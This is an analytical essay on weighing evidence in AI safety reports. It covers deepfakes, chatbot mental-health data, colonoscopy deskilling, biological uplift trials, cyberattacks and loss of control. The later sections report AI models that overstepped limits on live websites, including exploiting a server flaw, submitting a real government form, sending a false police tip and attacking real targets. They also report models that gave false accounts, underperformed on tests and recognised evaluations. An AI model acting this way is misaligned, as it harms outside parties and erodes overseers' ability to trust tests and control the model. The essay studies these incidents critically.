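The search method probably raised that share. To find the dedicated sites, the team used Google searches such as "deepfake porn website" and followed links from deepfake forums. Ordinary videos were harder to find because a YouTube search for "deepfake" mostly returned programmes about deepfakes, so the team counted videos from channels that specialised in making them and added results from three smaller video sites. The count could easily have missed a comic face-swap on an ordinary YouTube channel. In IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, Ajder acknowledged that his team had also largely skipped the dark web, which ordinary search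 engines do not cover, and had seldom looked beyond the English-speaking internet.

A share of videos is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since each of the ten most targeted women appeared in more than 100 videos. Ajder and colleagues report that 99% of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment, but they looked up professions in Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things. Private individuals seldom have entries there, so this method was unlikely to find many victims outside public life.

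Even a perfect count from 2019 would be weak evidence about 2026. The makers of those videos mostly used specialised face-swapping programs, some of which needed about 250 photographs of the target. The general-purpose image and video generators that the Safety Report covers reached the public later, and people also use them for advertisements, jokes and political propaganda. The pornographic share today could be well below 96%, even if the number of pornographic videos has grown enormously. Two academics told IEEE Spectrum in 2019 that the next step should be a peer-reviewed count led by a university, but more than six years later Bengio and colleagues were still citing the company's figure.

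Old figures are fairly easy to spot. A reader can check the original study for when the researchers collected their data, which may be long before publication. If the same percentage appears in document after document while the technology changes, it almost always comes from a single old source. For sexual deepfakes, the survey evidence is the better choice, although it also dates from 2023.

### Company data on chatbots and mental health

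For some harms, the only people who can see what is happening on a large scale are the companies that run the products. Bengio and colleagues cite data from OpenAI indicating that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. To turn this into a number of people, they take the figure of 700 million weekly users from a different study and multiply:

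700,000,000 × 0.0007 = 490,000

The arithmetic is correct, but the result looks more exact than it is. A percentage that rounds to 0.07% could be anywhere from 0.065% to 0.075%, or 455,000 to 525,000 people. The total also depends on the number of users, which was rising quickly.

Bengio and colleagues use the figure to say only that a "non-negligible number" of vulnerable people interact with these systems each week. It does not show that ChatGPT harms 490,000 people a week.

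OpenAI looks for signs in conversations, which are not diagnoses. Somebody writing a novel about a man with delusions might produce similar text. When a condition is rare, even a very good detector produces many false alarms. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every 3,000 healthy users, those errors would include about 233,000 people, nearly half of the estimate.

Many of the people whom the company flagged correctly would have been ill anyway. To learn whether ChatGPT makes such crises more common, we would need to know how often they occur among similar people who don't use it, and the Safety Report doesn't give that comparison. A rate of 0.07% would be alarming if the rate among those people were 0.01%, but not if it were 0.1%. Some of the flagged users may even have done better because they had a chatbot to talk to. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots designed for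 mental health care can bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression, and that people value being able to use them at any hour.

Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will show the same signs week after week.

The same data can seem reassuring as a tiny percentage and frightening as a six-figure number, so it helps to work out whichever form is missing. Bengio and colleagues also report that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. They give only the percentage, but with 700 million weekly users it amounts to about 1.05 million people.

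Company data are still valuable because a survey could not easily detect something that affects seven people in 10,000. OpenAI also had no obvious commercial reason to publicise the figure. But the company chooses the definitions and holds the conversation data, so outsiders cannot check the result or repeat the work.

### "Linked to" deaths

The two panels appear to disagree on whether chatbots cause mental illness. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that systematic studies were lacking and that there was "no clear evidence" that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stated in its executive summary that sycophantic AI "has been linked to" several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths.

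Both statements can be true. "Linked to" can mean that a study found a statistical association, that a family has made an allegation in court, or only that a person used a chatbot before dying. The deaths are documented, but that doesn't establish what caused them. The Safety Report's sentence is also easy to misread, because a lack of clear evidence doesn't show that chatbots are safe.

The statements also differ in scale. Bengio and colleagues are writing about causation in general, for which they would want studies of many people, while the UN Panel is writing about particular incidents. A chatbot could have contributed to one person's death, as some families allege, without any measurable rise in suicide among its users. Among hundreds of millions of users, some are also certain to die by suicide in any given week whatever the chatbot does, so a list of such cases cannot settle the general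 question of causation.

A government official who read only the UN wording could reasonably think the Panel had found a cause, because "linked to" often implies one in ordinary speech. A longer but much clearer wording would be "Some families allege that chatbots contributed to deaths, and researchers have not established whether they did."

The evidence that Bengio and colleagues collect suggests why causation is hard to establish. Some researchers think that general-purpose chatbots amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. Others find that people with existing vulnerabilities use AI more heavily, which would produce an association between heavy use and illness even if chatbots had no effect. Both could be happening. Results are also mixed for AI companions, which are chatbots built for emotional conversation. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness, while others find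 less loneliness or no measurable effect on social health.

The same problem affects a study of critical thinking in 666 people, which Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants who used AI tools more rated themselves lower on habits of critical thinking. The tools may have weakened these habits, or people who dislike thinking problems through may be more inclined to use AI.

Checking the wording helps readers spot an association presented as a cause. "Linked to", "associated with" and "after" all leave open whether one thing caused the other. Readers can then look for a comparison group and consider whether the supposed effect could have come first.

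A trial that randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or go without one would remove much of the doubt, but severe crises are too rare for a trial of ordinary size. At a rate of 0.07%, a group of 2,000 people would contain one or two people in crisis in a given week. Researchers would need roughly 34,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would also be unethical to expose people to a product to see whether it makes them psychotic. Linking companies' usage records to medical records, with proper privacy protections, is probably more realistic, but it would require the companies' cooperation.

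### Experiments on relying too much on AI

Experiments work better when the effect is common and the harm is mild. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

The first result is good evidence of cause, because researchers can randomly choose who has to make the extra effort and then compare the groups. The second is still an association, even though it comes from a randomised experiment, because researchers can't assign people an attitude. Neither result shows how often office workers or doctors let real errors through.

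### Did AI make doctors worse at finding tumours?

Taken literally, the 2026 Safety Report understates how much doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell after they had worked with it for several months. The report describes this ability as "approximately 6% lower", which would mean that a doctor who used to find 100 tumours now finds 94, but the original study found a much larger fall.

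*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics used the AI only on some days, and the researchers compared examinations done without it before and after its introduction.

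Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate. The Safety Report's "6%" should therefore read "6 percentage points", because a reader who takes it as a relative fall will underestimate the change by more than a factor of three. When a report says that one percentage fell by another, the figures before and after show whether the fall is relative or in percentage points.

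The measured fall in tumour detection was in less advanced growths. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect on serious disease.

The study has only limited bearing on general-purpose AI. The clinics used a narrow system that only detects polyps, a type of growth that includes adenomas, so the system falls outside the Safety Report's scope. The study can still serve as an analogy for what happens when people rely on a machine, though a doctor watching for marks on a screen is doing something quite different from a student asking a chatbot for an essay.

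Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 27% lower in the raw figures and 31% lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, so these two differences don't explain the result.

Other differences between the two periods might explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the examination. Doctors in a busier clinic could have examined patients more hastily. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds that the study included only 19 doctors and that their detection rate was low by American standards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, suggests seasonal variation and changes over time as other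 possible explanations. The earlier period began in September and the later one ended in March, so the study compared autumn with winter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

A comparison group would have helped a great deal. If similar clinics that never introduced AI had seen the same decline that winter, AI could hardly have been the cause.

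### What later colonoscopy studies found

The next test came after the Safety Report. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

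| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Neither group was significantly worse after losing it. Of the six experienced doctors, three ended with a lower rate than they started with and three ended with a higher one, as one might expect from chance.

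This weakens the case that AI does lasting damage to doctors' skills, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a moderate decline, because the plausible range extends to a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp. Among the beginners, ordinary learning over almost two years could have hidden some loss. The two teams are also not entirely separate, since Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

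Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after they began using it. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve for other reasons over so long a period, which would again mask a decline.

*Augmentation or erosion?* came out four months after the Norwegian trial, but its search found direct evidence on skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. A reader who relied on that review would miss the Norwegian evidence. When findings are this new, it helps to search for later studies that cite the original.

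How much this matters to patients depends on how often doctors work without the system. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points while it was in use. A clinic that always uses AI might have a higher detection rate than before, even if its doctors' unaided skills decline, as long as the system keeps working. The next edition of the Safety Report should say that in one Polish study, experienced doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it, and that a later Norwegian trial found no significant change once doctors had stopped using it.

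## Assessing dangers that have not yet occurred

As far as anyone knows, there has been no AI-assisted biological attack and no AI system has escaped human control, so assessors have no victims to count. Instead, they have to describe how each harm could come about, divide that account into parts and look for evidence on each part. This makes it easy to mistake good evidence on one part for evidence on the whole account.

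The 2026 Safety Report covers roughly the same five steps for assessing dangers that have not yet occurred in its sections on biological weapons and loss of control, though it does not present them as a numbered procedure.

| Step | What assessors do | What a positive result leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describe, step by step, who or what would cause the harm and how | Whether anyone will follow that route, and whether there are others |
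| Capabilities | List what an AI system would have to be able to do | Whether fewer abilities would be enough, or more are necessary |
| Tests | Measure whether current systems can do those things | Whether the ability carries over to real conditions |
| Use | Ask whether people would misuse the ability, or systems would use it unprompted | How often this would happen |
| Barriers | Work out what would still prevent the harm | Whether the barriers will hold against a determined person or a later model |

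A threat model is useful mainly because it gives people something specific to disagree about. It can also mislead, because each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as described. And if assessors find that one route to harm is blocked, they have learned little about the routes nobody wrote down.

How much an AI system helps with one step of an attack can be a poor guide to how much it helps the whole attack succeed. The real probabilities are unknown, but suppose an attack takes five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, so the chance of completing all five is about 3%. An AI system that made one step certain would raise this to about 6%. A system that only raised the chance at every step from 50% to 60% would raise it to nearly 8%. But if one step remained impossible, help with the others would make no difference.

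### Test scores and biological weapons

States have built biological weapons before, so the threat model has some historical basis. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a diagram of how such weapons are developed, which marks where general-purpose AI could help and where specialised biological tools could. They say chatbots can explain and adapt published information faster than a novice could find it with internet searches. Chatbots can also supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory.

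The best-known test of that skill concerns troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, and METR (2026) adds that the questions fell within the experts' own specialties. The 94% is the share of experts the model outperformed, not the share of questions it answered correctly or the chance that a beginner using it would succeed. Someone in a laboratory also has to notice that a procedure has failed, describe the problem accurately and carry out the remedy by hand.

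An uplift study tests more directly how much AI would help an attacker. Researchers give some people AI, give others a baseline such as internet access alone, and compare how well the two groups do. But asking volunteers to make a weapon would be dangerous and could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. How closely they resemble the dangerous ones is a matter of judgement. Proxy tasks don't require people to work in secret or handle dangerous material, as an attacker would have to.

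Bengio and colleagues report that early uplift studies found little or no effect, with most differences small enough to be due to chance. The samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and the models soon went out of date. A later study, which outsiders had not replicated, found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The Safety Report cites an Anthropic document for both that study and the company's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

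### What "could not rule out" means

In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, although they had not established that the models were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe three cases:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Its tests had not shown definitively that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would.
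- OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", as a precaution in the absence of "definitive evidence".
- Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

"We could not rule it out" is compatible with almost any probability above zero. It can mean that a model came close to a dangerous level, or only that the tests were too weak to tell. For example, a company that tested ten people could hardly ever rule out a moderate effect, even if its model were harmless.

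It is still a reasonable basis for action, since filters that block some questions do far less harm than a pandemic would, but it is poor evidence of danger. The Safety Report lists these releases among its key developments, and a hurried reader could mistake them for several independent findings that AI helps people build weapons.

### The larger trial of beginners

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had helped fund a further study of beginners but had not yet reported the results. A trial published the same month is very probably that study. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, randomly assigned participants to groups and kept investigators from knowing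 the assignments.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial run by the research organisation Active Site. Participants had very little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to work on tasks that together stood in for building a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

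| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, all participants | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, participants who stayed to the end | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse, but only nine people in the trial succeeded. The plausible range for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

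The cell-culture result favours AI, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It leaves out everyone who dropped out, and those who stayed may have differed between the groups. Among all participants, the advantage was similar (a ratio of 1.25) but fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also compared several tasks, which makes it more likely that a striking result would appear by chance. Active Site reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps. This is suggestive, but the steps are not independent, because someone who manages one is more likely to manage the next.

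The trial weakens the case for large uplift. Bengio and colleagues had written that controlled studies and benchmarks suggested AI models help substantially more than the internet does, but that larger studies would have to confirm this. This larger trial did not confirm it for beginners doing practical work with the models of mid-2025. It also did not show that those models were safe, because a company relying on this trial alone could not rule out that its model doubled a beginner's chances of success.

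The difference between o3's score and these results is an example of the evaluation gap, the failure of pre-release tests to predict usefulness or risk in real use. Another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), shows where the gap may lie. It tested beginners on biology problems solvable at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Beginners with AI did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

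These two studies are easy to reconcile. If a model already beats experts at written questions, a beginner can beat the experts too by copying its answers, so an uplift study that uses such questions largely measures the model's ability again. In a laboratory, a person has to turn the answer into careful manual work. The computer study still shows that beginners can get expert-level information from these systems despite the safeguards, which matters for the planning stages of an attack.

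### Experts, intentions and remaining barriers

Researchers also disagree about whom AI helps most. It may let beginners do things they could not do before, or it may mainly make trained people faster. A trial of beginners can't detect the second effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes results from exercises that Anthropic ran with specialists to test Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable public model. In one scenario, teams worked on viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model did not reach its second, higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz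 agrees, but asks what score would have reached it. Unless a company states this before the test, outsiders can't tell whether a rising score is close to the threshold.

None of these studies measures how many people want to carry out a biological attack. Volunteers in a trial have ordinary reasons for taking part, and governments classify much of what they know about hostile groups and states.

The last step is to assess what would still stop someone who wanted to carry out an attack and knew how. Attackers need equipment and regulated materials, and some experts think these obstacles remain serious for beginners. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, and disease surveillance can limit the damage from an outbreak. Safeguards on AI are uneven. Researchers have bypassed companies' filters, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its protections. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey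 in which only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the best-performing tools.

Barriers also explain why greater uplift need not raise risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial showed a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

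### Loss of control: capability, propensity and environment

The first step is much weaker for loss of control, which the Safety Report limits to cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Loss of control has no precedent, and Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. They organise the subject around three factors a system would need: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity (tendency) to use it, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity.

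On capability, they list abilities such as planning, deception, evading oversight and making copies of itself. They define these by what a system does, so "deception" here does not imply that a machine has intentions or feelings. Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough. Several of the most alarming results come only from experiments:

- Models that researchers told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then gave false accounts of what they had done.
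- A model copied code and weights (the numbers a network learns in training) to new servers, after researchers presented them as its own.
- Models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that systems showed such behaviour only in rudimentary forms, and that they usually failed in basic ways or were caught. They also judged that agents could not yet work alone long enough to carry out a complex plan. That judgement is now dated. The Safety Report's chart of abilities relevant to self-copying covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were both about a year old or older when the report came out. The report also says that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued, that length grew by a factor of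 about 2.7 in the ten months after publication.

An AI system could develop a propensity to undermine control because people instruct it to or because its training goes wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned the wrong goal, although its behaviour had looked right throughout training. The experiment shows clearly how such a mistake can arise, but ignoring a coin is very different from resisting shutdown.

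People control the third factor, the environment, most directly. Bengio and colleagues divide it into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities than an agent with access to cloud computing. Removing any one of the three factors would in principle prevent loss of control, but they are not fully independent, because a sufficiently capable system may be able to gain access that nobody gave it.

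### Unintended actions on real websites

Events later in 2026 showed that some of this behaviour also occurs outside simulated environments. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models acted on other organisations' live websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The cases fell into four groups: exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

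Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two incidents in more detail. When Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, it found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

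The most widely reported case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip suggested that the sender remembered seeing someone near the scene, but it went to spam and never reached the department's crime centre. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

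Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model works around an obstacle when it should stop. It called the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for the cases it described. In the OECD's terms, the false tip was probably closer to a hazard than an incident, since nobody acted on it. The company then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government said it would require AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models.

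All three factors were present to some degree. The models could find ways around restrictions, they tended to do so when a task was blocked, and they had access to the live internet. But they were trying to complete tasks that people had given them, and Anthropic could take away their access. This is good evidence that models overstep limits outside simulations, but very weak evidence that they would try to escape human control.

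Anthropic had earlier disclosed more serious cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the fourth case in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

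The four cases in 481 million transcripts don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. A useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had both access and a reason to use it. That number is known for one test, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. The company's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so that percentage doesn't apply to ordinary use.

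### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. It matters most when the test result is reassuring, because the model may behave well only when it suspects that someone is checking.

Safety tests are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with the research. The models also differed in how often they raised the possibility of a test without prompting. A clean result is stronger evidence when the model seldom suspects a test.

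Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 test runs. If every run is informative, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is below about 3%. Now suppose the model suspects a test in 80 of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 20 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 14%. If it suspects a test in 96 runs, only four are informative and the limit is about 53%. These higher limits assume the worst case, because suspicion may not change the model's behaviour at all.

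That last figure is plausible. On 2 December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its testing of models before release. In 96% of runs of one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The percentage applies only to that test, not to the model's use in general. It also doesn't show whether the model believed it was being evaluated, or whether considering the possibility changed its behaviour.

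Evaluators can't rely on models to disclose when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside a model. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open model. The classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones, and they correctly labelled existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that those evaluations already looked artificial. This shows that the information was present inside the model, but not that the model used it.

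Using a method that also examines internal activity, Anthropic estimated that a model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. Readers need that estimate because the audit understated the risk if awareness made the model behave better, and overstated it if the model treated a scenario as a game and behaved worse.

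OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reasoned about the tests themselves. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which surprised the researchers. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even where they gave the wrong rate. Discarding every reassuring result would be a mistake, but a low rate of misbehavior in a test does not reliably predict the rate in real use.

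Besides evaluation awareness, tests can mislead because models cheat by finding ways to score well without doing the task. AISI warns that its counts of such attempts are minimum estimates, because its monitor may miss some. In one cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. A test score may therefore overstate a model's ability because the model cheated, or understate it because the model deliberately underperformed.

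It can also be unclear why models improve. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the British hacking scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could be better at recognizing tests.

### Are laboratory set-ups too artificial?

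Sceptics have good reason to criticise some of the experiments. An instruction to achieve a goal "at all costs" invites extreme behaviour, and few employers would give it. Researchers may also build a scenario so that misconduct is the obvious next move. The human writing used to train models includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a model may simply be continuing one. On this view, a dramatic transcript mostly reflects how skilfully the researchers designed the scenario.

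Researchers who run such experiments don't usually present them as estimates of how often failures will occur. Anthropic describes its simulated cases as concrete anchor points for otherwise abstract threat models, so that others can measure similar failures. Engineers likewise learn from artificial crash tests without knowing how many cars will crash, but they understand the physics of a collision much better than anyone understands how a model's behaviour carries over to a new setting.

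The British hacking test provides a stronger reply. The model attempted a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) against real targets. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. They found that Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

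If a model can mistake real people for simulated ones, its belief that it is in a simulation does not excuse its actions there. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real. Similarly, when Anthropic altered a transcript from one of the earlier incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

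This answers part of the objection, since laboratory misconduct can't be dismissed just because the model thought it was in a laboratory. But all these models had instructions to attack computer systems, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* also notes that in one of the July cases, an unreleased model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was a real organisation. Readers can judge a laboratory result better if they know what the researchers told the model to do, how many set-ups they tried and whether the behaviour persisted after small changes in the wording.

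Recent evidence casts doubt on the view of other sceptics, who accept that models may misbehave but expect monitoring to catch them before the damage is serious. Their view was reasonable in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues reported that people usually detected such behaviour in experiments. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anthropic also failed to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days, although sending it took no special skill and the model made no reported effort to hide it.

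## Judging harms that have begun but whose future size is unknown

Some AI risks have already harmed people and could become much larger. Criminals use AI to break into computers, political groups use it to write propaganda, and some employers may be hiring fewer young people because of it. For each of these, a panel has field evidence of what has happened in the world and laboratory evidence of what AI systems can do under controlled conditions. Field evidence usually arrives late and rarely isolates the effect of AI, while experiments isolate it well but often in conditions that few people ordinarily meet. The 2026 Safety Report had to combine the two, and some of its conclusions are already out of date because of events since February.

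### AI's share in the rise in cyberattacks

Bengio and colleagues include a table that separates three questions people often run together. Did a type of attack become more common between 2024 and 2025? Is there evidence that attackers use AI for it? Did AI probably contribute to the change? In shortened form, their answers are:

| Activity | Observed trend | Evidence of AI use | AI's probable contribution |
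|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Up: identity-based attacks rose 32% in the first half of 2025 | Confirmed in real operations | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | High and steady | Confirmed in real operations | Likely contributed |
| Stealing data and passwords | Up: ten major ransomware families took 92.7% more data | Signs that AI can meaningfully help | Limited, probably secondary to other causes |
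| Developing attacks | Up: attackers exploit new flaws sooner | Signs that AI can meaningfully help | Some, probably secondary to other causes |

Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or money, and ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Bengio and colleagues think AI mattered least for stolen data, although they add that some attackers would probably not have acted without AI. Stolen data also shows the largest increase, so someone who saw only the trends would probably blame AI most for it.

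In the first two rows, the last column gives the writers' confidence that AI contributed, not the size of the contribution. They think AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, because it can clearly do the work and several sources report attackers using it, but it could account for 2% of the rise or for 80%. Influence operations held steady, so it isn't clear what change AI is supposed to have contributed to. AI may simply have replaced human writers.

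The sources also overlap, with one industry reference supplying evidence in all four rows, including both the 32% rise in identity-based attacks and the suggestion that AI may explain it. Security companies see more attacks than almost anyone else, but they also sell protection against them.

### Why more attacks don't prove an AI effect

Counts of cyberattacks can rise because defenders notice more of them, just as incident databases grow when journalists take an interest. Even a real rise could have causes other than AI, such as larger ransoms, more businesses online or a conflict between states.

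There may no longer be any attackers who don't use AI, which would make it impossible to measure AI's effect by comparing them with attackers who do. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, says that all attackers probably now use AI in some capacity and have benefited from it. If so, investigators who confirm that a particular gang used AI learn almost nothing about whether AI changed the outcome.

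A panel can still check which kinds of attack increased. If AI is responsible, the increase should be largest in attacks that rely on tasks AI does well, such as writing code to exploit a published flaw, and smallest in those where it offers little help, such as bribing an employee. An equal increase in both would point to another cause.

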